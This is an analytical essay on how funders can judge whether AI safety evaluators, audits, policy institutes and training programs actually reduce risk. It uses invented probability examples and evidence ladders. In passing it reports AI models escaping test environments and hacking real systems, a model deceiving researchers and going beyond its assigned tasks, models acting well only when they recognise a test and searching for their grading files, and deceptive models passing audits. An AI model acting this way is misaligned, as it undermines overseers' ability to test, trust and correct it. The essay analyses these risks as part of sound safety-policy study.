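The first is that the law requires external, independent audits. In 2023 Apollo saw goodwill toward audits at the leading companies but expected it to fade, because more capable models would be both more profitable to release and more dangerous. Companies that choose their own auditors would tend to choose cheap, lenient ones, so Apollo wanted regulators to choose instead.

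The second assumption is that the law requires action after a worrying result. Apollo wrote that if recommendations lead to no improvement in safety, "there is not much point in doing audits." Much of the dispute about evaluators concerns these two assumptions.

Apollo also assumes that people can make AI safe by studying the kinds of systems that exist today. This matters for the claim that action lowers risk, because a delay helps most if somebody can use the time to fix the problem. If advanced AI is impossible to control, or if a sudden leap in ability produces a system that evades every test at once, finding flaws will not lead to repairs. No one knows whether the assumption is true, so the link between action and lower risk is unverified.

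The fourth assumption is that audits are quick and inexpensive enough to be practical. Developers will avoid slow and expensive audits unless the law requires them, and a model that keeps learning after its release may need repeated audits. Time is already a constraint. Some outside reviewers get no access before a release, others get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a week mostly has to run tests it already has.

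The fifth is that developers can build a model safely before the auditors arrive. Apollo specifically worried that a model could copy itself out of the company during training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that during the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. Escaping a test environment isn't the same as copying itself out of the company, but it means that harm can occur before anyone audits the finished product. Apollo Research drew that conclusion in September 2026, arguing that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

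Sixth, Apollo assumes that only a few organizations can build the most powerful systems. Auditors could not keep up if everyone could train such a system or heavily modify an existing one. Publishing a model for anyone to download weakens this assumption, because users can remove its safeguards after the audit.

The seventh is progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Apollo acknowledged that tests of behavior can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent. Better interpretability might allow stronger claims, but the tools of 2023 were not good enough. In September 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

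The last assumption is that developers do not train their models to pass the audits. Apollo suggested keeping some tests secret and using them rarely. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. The rate of this awareness was 1–2% in one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 20.6% in an experimental one. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behavior increased, which suggests that some of the good behavior depended on the models recognizing the test.

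### Do evaluations help without a law behind them?

The critics who question evaluators' independence also reject this theory of change. They think evaluations help only where the law forbids companies to build or release dangerous systems, and Apollo concedes this in its first two assumptions. In 2026 they argued that no such law existed, and they knew of no model that had been blocked, postponed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. They would therefore move money and staff from evaluation to campaigning for such a law. One of them advises an advocacy group that would benefit from this change, though that does not make the argument wrong.

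The critics also object that evaluations shift the burden of proof. They think that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its developer should have to show that it will not. With evaluations, a company can instead proceed unless an evaluator shows that a particular model is dangerous. In the critics' view, evaluators do free safety work for the companies and make this arrangement look responsible.

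Defenders answer that relevant laws exist, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped pass them. This is a fair correction, but the laws require less than Apollo assumed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The EU's Code of Practice asks for outside evaluation of the most serious risks, but signing it is voluntary.

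A second reply is that legislators find it hard to require a test nobody has invented. If working methods and trained evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their use compulsory. Without them, legislators must create an agency with broad powers and trust it to work out the details, which takes more political will. The state of the methods supports this reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Reaching higher levels would take many more competent auditors and technical work that has not yet been done.

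This is a good argument for developing tests, but it depends on a different chain of claims. The evaluator's methods have to work, lawmakers have to adopt them, a regulator has to enforce them, and companies have to change what they do. A funder with this goal should look for methods a regulator could use, and should not count another confidential report to a company as progress. The argument that rules need tested methods would no longer be much of a defense if lawmakers left good methods unused for ten years.

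Defenders say the burden of proof already lies with the public, because in most countries an activity is legal until someone persuades lawmakers to restrict it. They point to American drug regulation, which Congress tightened over decades. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. Earlier rules prepared the way for this requirement, but passing it also took public outcry over a disaster. This history supports building up expertise early, but gives less support to the idea that expertise alone will change the law.

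### What changed in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the rules cover companies outside Europe that offer a model there, and that refusing to supply information is itself punishable. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

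These powers largely satisfy Apollo's second assumption, but they allow the Commission to act after a worrying evaluation without requiring it to. Its first formal step was modest. On August 24, its AI Office sent companies requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* described the intended approach as "constructive dialogue."

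The office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also cannot use its powers on a hazard it has not heard about, and news does not always reach it. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

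By September 2026, California had also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The critics' claim that no relevant law exists is now out of date, but their narrower point, that a bad evaluation does not automatically stop a release, is harder to dismiss.

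Companies have also begun to hold models back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of concerns its own researchers had raised. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the decision as a cancellation and traces it to internal testing, in which the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Two days later, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for now. The title of AFP's report, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), gives the reason, but those concerns could have come from inside or outside the company.

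Anthropic followed on November 30 with a six-week delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, fell below the standard that more capable models need. He added that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

These decisions show that a safety finding can delay a valuable product, even without a law that forbids the release. They are weaker evidence that an outside evaluation can stop a release, because OpenAI and Anthropic both credited their own staff. They also make the counterfactual claim harder to defend, because a company that finds a flaw itself might have acted without any outside report. But outside evaluators may have helped build the tests and standards that the companies' staff now use, and press accounts of a release decision would probably leave that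 out.

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators inside the company should find more problems, and find them sooner. But if staff and evaluators discover a problem together, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company would have found it alone. A dated log of who reported what would help outsiders judge this.

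Outside testing also depends on being given access to the models, and without access the quality of the tests hardly matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in late September the two companies did not plan to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute. The US government had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times summary of a Telegraph story, says the government had dropped the request by October 11.

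In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, added that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict. Even flawless tests of each model could therefore miss what happens when many copies work together.

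### A worked example with invented numbers

Multiplication makes it easier to see which claim matters most. All the numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for any real evaluator.

Suppose one of the six models the hypothetical evaluator tests this year has a dangerous capability that its developer has not noticed. Each number below is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did.

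| Step | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| The evaluator finds the hazard | 0.6 |
| The finding reaches a decision-maker | 0.8 |
| The decision-maker acts | 0.2 |
| The action lowers the risk | 0.5 |

The evaluator delivered all six reports, but the chance that all four steps happen is only 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.048, or slightly less than one in 20.

In Brinkman and colleagues' terms, adoption is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and effectiveness is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. An evaluator who counts being read as adoption would report 0.8 instead of 0.16 and consider that a success.

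A result of 0.048 doesn't establish means-ends decoupling, but evidence that one of the four chances was close to zero would. If every year brought one such hazard, a funder paying $2 million a year would spend about $42 million for each time the risk fell, which could be a bargain or a waste depending on how dangerous the hazard is.

The critics and defenders disagree mostly about the chance that the decision-maker acts. Changing only that number gives:

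| Chance that the decision-maker acts | Chance that the risk falls |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.192 |

A critic might put the chance that decision-makers act at 0.05 for a company under commercial pressure with no legal restraint. A law that reliably stopped dangerous releases might raise it to 0.8, making the same six reports 16 times as useful. Better testing has less room to help. If the evaluator found every hazard but the chance of action stayed at 0.2, the result would rise from 0.048 to 0.08. Raising that chance to 0.4 without improving testing would give 0.096.

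A strict law could also make testing harder, because a company that loses money on every bad result has more reason to train its models to pass. If the chance of action rises to 0.8 but the chance of finding the hazard falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the result is 0.096. This is twice the original figure, but half of what it would be if the chance of finding the hazard had stayed at 0.6.

The calculation so far leaves out what would have happened without the evaluator. If there is an even chance that the company's own testers would have found the hazard in time and prompted the same action, the evaluator's contribution halves to 0.024. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as the reports helping to produce a law that lowers risk. If the chance of that is 0.03 and independent of the original route, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.952 × 0.97), or about 0.077 before allowing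 for what would have happened anyway. The second route could be the larger one for an evaluator that mainly develops methods for regulators.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because splitting a good plan into enough steps can make it look hopeless. Ten steps with a 0.8 chance each give only a 0.11 chance of overall success. The steps should be ones that can fail separately, and the person estimating each step should assume that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, a company that has given an evaluator access and read a frightening report is more likely to act than an average company.

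### When a clean report does harm

In the example so far, an evaluator can at worst make no difference. But Apollo Research noted in 2023 that audits could do more harm than good by giving people false confidence in an unsafe system. An auditor might honestly overrate its tests, or a developer might use the audit to make an unsafe system look safe. Apollo expected careful communication and better methods to keep this risk small. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* was less sure, and warned of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence."

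The hypothetical evaluator has a 0.4 chance of missing the hazard and issuing a clean report. Suppose that report has a 0.8 chance of reaching the decision-maker, who then has a 0.2 chance of dropping a precaution, such as a second round of internal tests. If dropping it has a 0.5 chance of raising the risk, the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.032. If the harm is as large as the benefit would have been, the evaluator's net effect shrinks from 0.048 to 0.016.

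Small changes in these numbers can eliminate the remaining benefit. If the chance that a clean report leads someone to drop a precaution is 0.3 instead of 0.2, harm and benefit cancel exactly. If that chance stays at 0.2 but the evaluator finds only 0.4 of hazards, the net effect is 0.032 − 0.048 = −0.016, and the world would be slightly safer without the reports. When a good report and a false one are equally likely to change what the company does, as they are when both chances are 0.2, the evaluator has to find more than half of the hazards to lower risk.

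Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns that a deceptive model that knows it is being tested could appear harmless and behave differently after release. With such a model, evaluators would be less likely to find the hazard and more likely to issue a clean report.

An evaluator can limit the damage by writing down what its staff looked for, how long they spent and what they could have missed, instead of issuing anything resembling a certificate. A funder can ask the companies whether they dropped any practices after a clean report. The evaluator can also measure how often it finds hazards. A colleague could hide a known dangerous behavior in each of 20 test models and count how many the staff catch. If they caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 0.6, with a plausible range of about 0.36 to 0.81, so the evaluator still couldn't be sure that it finds more than half. Planted hazards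 may also be easier to find than real ones.

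## Check whether anyone acts on the work

A funder can often find out whether the company delayed a release, and sometimes why, even though nobody can observe whether the delay made a catastrophe less likely. The funder is then checking for uptake, which means that an outside party uses or acts on a group's work. If nobody ever acts on the hypothetical evaluator's reports, the funder can conclude that the reports have not lowered the risk by that route, however likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

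### An order of evidence

Evidence of uptake can be weak or strong. For the evaluator it might look like this, with the weakest kind at the top:

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator posts its report | Whether anyone read it |
| Citation | A policy paper mentions the report in a footnote | Whether the report affected the paper's argument |
| Named use | A company writes that it ran the evaluator's test on a new model | Whether the result mattered to anyone there |
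| Costly action by an outsider | The company spends two months building a safeguard against the hazard in the report | Whether it would have built the safeguard anyway |
| A decision that would otherwise have gone differently | Minutes show that managers approved a release on Monday and postponed it on Thursday because of the report | Whether the delay lowered the risk |

People seldom spend money or time, or risk their reputation, on work they consider useless, so these actions are stronger evidence than a footnote, which takes little effort to add. The order ranks the strength of the evidence, not the value of the work. A confidential phone call that stops a dangerous release would never appear as a publication or a citation.

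A small case from 2026 shows what the strongest kind of evidence that someone acted on the work can look like. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist criticized training programs for publishing so little about their results. ML4Good, which runs such programs, replied that the post had nudged it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. We have only ML4Good's word for this, but it named both the decision and its cause.

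### What grantees report

Organizations tend to report the weaker kinds of evidence, which they control. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (Lewars, 2026) describes a grantee that reported 20 policy recommendations to a donor as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that only 20% of them, or four, had been even partly implemented.

Lewars, who advises large donors and sells help with monitoring, doesn't call this a bad result. It would be a remarkable year if all four were changes to national law, but promises to hold a meeting might be worth little. Officials may also have already planned to do some of the four. A think tank can raise its success rate by recommending whatever a government is about to do.

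In the discussion under the article, somebody suggested judging placement programs by whether their people stay in a target institution for 24 months. Lewars thought this was not enough and recalled an organization that had placed a staff member in government. The organization reported that this person had written a memo to the National Security Council about an AI safety decision. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended. Somebody had trusted the new staff member with an important memo, which is better evidence than a citation. But a donor who read only the organization's account would have thought the memo had influenced the decision. One ignored memo is weak evidence about the program as a whole, since the administration may follow the same person's advice next time.

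For *Legibility in the coming wave*, the Berlin think tank Future Matters surveyed 22 major donors who earn to give, meaning that they take well-paid jobs to donate much of the income. According to Lewars, 13 of the 22, including four of the six who worked at frontier AI labs, could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Future Matters blames poor legibility, meaning that outsiders find it hard to see what the work does. Lewars puts more of the blame on donors, who could agree on targets with a grantee before paying and ask how likely the grantee is to reach each one.

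The survey is too small to show how common this doubt is. Even if the 22 respondents were a random sample of such donors, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 79%. The survey also measures what donors know, and their uncertainty about whether the work achieves anything does not show that it achieves nothing.

### Forecasts for 18 proposals

A funder choosing between proposals has to guess whether anyone will act on the work. FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, used it on 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding at the end of July 2026. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, the company asks of each proposal whether a named outsider will, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that stakes something on work the project produces after August 1, 2026. It specified the outsider and the action for each proposal, and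 left out projects the question did not suit, such as those that mainly raise public awareness.

For each proposal, the tool made forecasts for three possible contributions from a single donor: nothing, part of the remaining budget, or all of it. Other funders may still step in if the donor gives nothing, so the difference between the forecasts estimates what the donor's money would add. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

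| Group | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Amount sought | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount | Cost per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Its campaign statements list 250 parliamentarians from the European Parliament or G7 countries other than the US | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated AI safety groups or researchers build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | $37,000 |
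| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated AI safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |

The last column shows the amount sought divided by the gain. ControlAI, an advocacy group, would gain 31 points from $1 million, or about $32,000 per point.

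Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, spends six times as much per outcome as ControlAI, but that doesn't make ControlAI six times as good a use of money, because the outcomes differ. A parliamentarian can sign a statement in a minute and forget it, while a company that names a tool in an official evaluation has used it in its testing. A donor who thinks Transluce's outcome is worth ten times as much as ControlAI's should prefer Transluce.

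The figures also depend on the target FutureSearch chose. By its count, ControlAI started with 120 to 130 qualifying names, so reaching 250 takes about four more a month for 29 months. If the target had been 140, ControlAI would probably have reached it without this donor, and $1 million would have seemed to achieve very little. The cost per percentage point also rises with the size of the gift. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance from 39% to 54%, at about $17,000 a point, and the next $750,000 adds 16 points at about $47,000 each.

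Transluce and Timaeus have the same price for different reasons. Transluce has trouble getting public credit. According to FutureSearch's published reasoning, many organizations already use its tools privately, but companies tend to name the evaluators they work with, such as METR or Apollo Research, and not the software that helped them read a model's transcripts. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 mentioned a Transluce tool, but later reports on flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

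Timaeus, a technical research group, has merged into a larger nonprofit called Resolution, which aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The extra $589,000 therefore makes little difference to whether anyone uses its methods. Even without money from this donor, Timaeus had the fourth-highest chance of the 18, so its high price per point doesn't indicate poor work. The price is also imprecise because the three-point gain is the difference between two rounded numbers. It would be $295,000 if the gain were two points and $147,000 if it were four.

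Across all 18 proposals, the cost per point ranges from $5,000 at AI Safety Camp to about $322,000 at the research group Forethought. The camp's figure is low mainly because it sought only $50,000. Even with the full amount, it has a 26% chance of reaching its outcome.

Some of the outcomes are weaker evidence of action than the question's wording implies. FutureSearch excludes passing citations, but Palisade Research can still succeed if two congressional hearings or government publications cite its findings. An official who cites a finding may not have based any decision on it.

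Nobody will know how accurate the forecasts are until the end of 2028. FutureSearch reports that its tool has beaten the leading general-purpose AI agents on thousands of other questions, but the company sells the tool and ran that comparison itself. It also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, and published the differences:

| Group | Chance with $0, FutureSearch's tool | Chance with $0, Claude Code |
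|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |

Claude Code and FutureSearch's tool differ by 17 points on the GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how a model was trained. That difference is larger than the 16-point gain FutureSearch's tool predicts for the lab from $2.47 million. Claude Code made mistakes about ControlAI, relying on the group's own count of supporters and treating an evaluation by people with ties to the group as independent. It did better on the GPAI Policy Lab, finding that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises the EU on the AI Act. FutureSearch's tool had missed this.

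FutureSearch didn't contact the applicants, and its tool only searched online, so it was unlikely to find uptake that users keep private. The obstacles it identified are probably more useful to a funder than the percentages. For example, a funder who knows that companies use Transluce's tools without saying so knows whom to call.

### A policy institute's report

An organization reviewing its own year has better information than a forecaster, but it may still leave out what would have happened without its work. GovAI, a London policy institute, aims to help decision-makers in government and industry manage the arrival of advanced AI. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is most detailed about outputs. The institute spent $11.9 million, nearly twice as much as in 2024, expanded its research team from 11 to 17, and published work on subjects from bioterrorism to the cost of data centers in the United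 Arab Emirates.

GovAI also reports that policymakers and companies have drawn on its staff and their expertise. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how AI companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Britain's technology department and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, hosted GovAI staff on secondment, and GovAI researchers gave AI companies comments on their safety frameworks. This is much better evidence than a list of papers, because it shows that people who write rules gave a GovAI researcher a role in writing them.

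But GovAI doesn't say in its account of its policy work what Anderljung changed in the Code, or what the Code would have contained with a different vice-chair. A funder could learn more by asking for two or three passages that changed during drafting, then asking another participant to identify who proposed the changes and who resisted them.

GovAI also trains people through three-month fellowships. The figure for 2025 is 74 fellows in its director's note and 81 in a later chapter, out of 18,000 applications. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but GovAI does not compare them with similar people who did not become fellows. Its staff know how to make such a comparison, since a GovAI team ran a randomized trial of AI tools for legal work in 2025 and found large productivity gains on most tasks. Thousands of rejected applicants also make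 the fellowship easier to study than the drafting of an EU code, which no one could randomize.

### What training programs measure

MATS, the research training program, has tried harder to estimate its counterfactual effect by asking its alumni. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of respondents said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, added that 78% had said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus was more cautious. He thought MATS had probably sped up by more than a year a research agenda that would have come into existence anyway.

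These answers are more informative than a placement rate, but they are still opinions, and only 46% of alumni responded. If none of the others would have answered "possibly" or "probably," the 78% would fall to about 36% of all alumni. The 78% also combines "probably" with "possibly," which is a weak answer. 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggested to Thomas-Walters that MATS may select people already on their way into the field.

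A newer survey, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, has the same weakness. It analyzes 123 responses from the third quarter of 2025 and warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that respondents' views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

Other programs publish less. Thomas-Walters examined 17 of them, including MATS but not GovAI's fellowships, and found that none had published a comparison group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has raised $35 million, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or say how many graduates it counted.

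Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The lack of a published comparison therefore doesn't prove that nobody has looked, but it leaves smaller donors and applicants with only the survey.

Thomas-Walters says a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have found such work without the program and the employer would not have hired somebody equally good. Suppose 80% of a program's graduates find jobs in AI safety, half of those needed the program to do so, and in half of those cases the employer had no equally good candidate. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of graduates are a net gain for the field. The remaining placements may still have some value. Kidd said the main aim of MATS is to speed people into the field, and another commenter pointed out that employers save effort when a program has already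 screened the candidates. A placement rate doesn't measure those benefits, so evidence for them would have to come from hiring dates and employers' costs.

Programs already have much of what they need for a better test. They score applicants and reject most of them, so they could compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be similar except that they missed the program. Suppose 60 people barely got in and 60 barely missed, and eighteen months later 48 of those admitted and 36 of those rejected work in AI safety. The program could advertise an 80% placement rate, but 60% of similar people found work in the field without it, so its effect is about 20 percentage points. With so few people, the plausible range is about 4 to 36 points. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling several programs and choosing the measures before anyone sees the results.

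A commenter who works with ML4Good objected that a program exists mainly for its three or so best participants, who are far above the cutoff. When another commenter suggested that one person in a cohort might account for half of its impact, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both could be right, and comparing applicants near the cutoff would not settle the disagreement. That comparison would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the program should exist.

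Kidd had a different worry about a suggestion to admit applicants by lottery. MATS relies on volunteer mentors who choose their own fellows, and Kidd thinks AI may reach human-level generality in only a few years, leaving too little time to use a cohort for an experiment. Programs could avoid both problems by looking up what past applicants went on to do, though they would need consent or another legal basis for using the data.

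### Failure, delay and private use

When nobody seems to have acted on a group's work, the funder has to find out why.

| What the funder finds | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Companies confirm in confidence that they use the evaluator's tests | Private uptake |
| A regulator is writing the tests into rules due in two years | Slow uptake |
| Reports keep arriving after companies have settled their release dates | A means-ends gap that earlier delivery might close |
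| Companies receive the findings in time and repeatedly set them aside | A means-ends gap on that route |
| Companies praise the reports, but their records show that they had already made the same decisions | A means-ends gap on that route, despite visible uptake |
| A large study finds that a program's graduates enter the field no more often, and no sooner, than people who narrowly missed it | A means-ends gap, if the program exists to bring people into the field |

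A year in which no one acts on an evaluator's findings proves little. In the invented example, a decision-maker who learned of a hazard had a 0.2 chance of acting. At that rate, six findings in a row would be ignored 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). For fifteen findings, the figure is only 3.5%, and by then the funder should suspect that the real chance of action is lower than 0.2. If all 15 went to the same company, the result is better evidence about that company than about the evaluator's work in general.

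Time limits can also make slow uptake look like failure. FutureSearch estimates that even under good conditions, the GPAI Policy Lab's prototypes will not be ready until between late 2027 and mid-2028, which leaves outsiders little time to adopt them before the forecast's deadline of December 2028. If nobody has adopted them by then, the schedule is the likely explanation, but the same result in 2032 would be a much worse sign. Before paying, a funder can ask the group who should be using the work and by what date.

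Private uptake is harder to judge, because any group can say that its influence is secret. Secrecy is sometimes justified. Future Matters notes that a policy group can damage its most important relationships by claiming credit in public. But people who used the work can still talk to a funder in confidence. Lewars has found it surprisingly effective to call congressional staff and ask how much influence a group had. The funder should ask what they used, when, and what they would have done otherwise. If an evaluator cannot name one person who would take that call after five years of work, private uptake is no longer a convincing explanation.

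Even a clear gap on one route doesn't mean the whole organization is ineffective. If companies ignore the evaluator's confidential reports but a regulator adopts its methods, the funder should stop paying for new reports and consider paying for the methods.

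## Judge an effect on existential risk that cannot be observed

A funder who has evidence that a company acted on an evaluator's report still doesn't know whether a catastrophe became less likely. Researchers have determined whether some programs with measurable goals achieved them, and in two well-known cases they confirmed a means-ends gap.

### Two confirmed gaps

Microcredit lenders make small loans to poor people. Supporters long presented these loans as a way out of poverty, and pointed to the number of borrowers and how reliably they repaid. In January 2015 an economics journal published six randomized trials of microcredit, from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. The lenders made the loans, so their practice matched their policy. But the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, who introduced the papers, found only modest benefits and little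 sign that the average household became less poor.

In the Indian trial, a lender opened branches in 52 neighborhoods chosen at random from 104 in Hyderabad. Households there became 8.4 percentage points more likely to have a microcredit loan. Existing businesses invested more and earned higher profits, but household consumption and measures of health, education and women's empowerment did not rise significantly.

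A trial like this can miss a benefit because most households in the chosen neighborhoods never borrow. If each additional borrower gained $120 a year, the neighborhood average would rise by only about $10. The Bosnian researchers avoided this problem by having a lender offer loans to a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Those offered loans were more likely to run businesses afterward, but there was some evidence that their households consumed less. A bad lender or a bad year might explain one disappointing trial, but six trials in six countries are much harder to dismiss, at least for a lender that promised to reduce poverty. A lender that promised only to give poor people more choice about when to spend and invest may have no gap between its promise and its results.

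The second program did harm. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began describing prison in brutal terms to visiting teenagers, hoping to frighten them away from crime. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, recount how a 1979 television documentary made the program famous. The documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the program. It was very cheap, with one version in Maryland costing less than $1 per participant.

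The documentary gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not visited a prison. If 97% of them would also have stayed out of trouble for three months, a 94% success rate would suggest that the visits did harm. The same researchers' Cochrane review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2022), covers nine randomized trials that compared visitors with non-visitors. The trials included 946 young people in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. In the seven trials with usable official records, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high for those who went on the visits, with a plausible range of 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of the teenagers who stayed away offended again, about 42% of the visitors would.

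The researchers also checked whether one weak trial had produced the result. The ratio fell to 1.47 when they excluded a poorly randomized trial and rose to 1.96 when they excluded one with many participants lost to follow-up, so it stayed above 1 in both cases.

The program continued even after this. A 1999 sequel to the documentary reported that 10 of 12 teenagers had gone three months without offending, again without a comparison group. A later television series based on the idea became the most popular in its channel's history.

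### What existential risk lacks

Researchers could measure the effect of the prison visits because they had hundreds of teenagers, a comparison group and an outcome that appeared within months. An AI safety group's effect on existential risk can't be measured this way, because we can't compare our world with one in which the hypothetical evaluator doesn't exist, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

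Suppose the evaluator's ten people lower the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9.9%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to observe about 1.4 million worlds with the evaluator and 1.4 million without it.

Waiting for the century to end would not help much in judging a single group either. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90.1% if the evaluator lowers risk and 90% if it does not. A funder who began 30% confident that the evaluator lowers risk would end the century at 30.02% if there was no catastrophe and 29.8% if there was one.

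Researchers can test earlier steps, such as whether an evaluator finds planted hazards, but they cannot run a trial on the last step, which is whether a safer decision lowers the chance of extinction. Evidence about that step has to be indirect, and it can be very useful or almost useless.

### How far indirect evidence can move a funder

Evidence is informative to the extent that it is more likely if the evaluator lowers risk than if it does not. If a funder cannot tell 1,000 evaluators apart and thinks 300 of them lower risk, it starts by giving each one a 30% chance of doing so.

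Suppose policy papers cite the work of 90% of the 300 evaluators that lower risk and 80% of the 700 others. That makes 270 cited evaluators from the first group and 560 from the second. If the funder learns that policy papers have cited its evaluator, the chance that the evaluator lowers risk rises only from 30% to 270 out of 830, or about 33%, because most evaluators in both groups are cited.

Now suppose that in a given year 20% of the evaluators that lower risk change a release decision, compared with 2% of the others. Then 60 evaluators that lower risk and 14 others change a decision, so an evaluator that has changed one has a 60 in 74 chance of lowering risk, or about 81%.

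| What the funder learns | Likelihood if the evaluator lowers risk | Likelihood if it does not | Chance that it lowers risk, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy papers cite it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| It changed a release decision this year | 0.2 | 0.02 | 81% |
| It changed no release decision this year | 0.8 | 0.98 | 26% |

Five years in a row without a changed decision would lower the figure to about 13%, if the years were independent.

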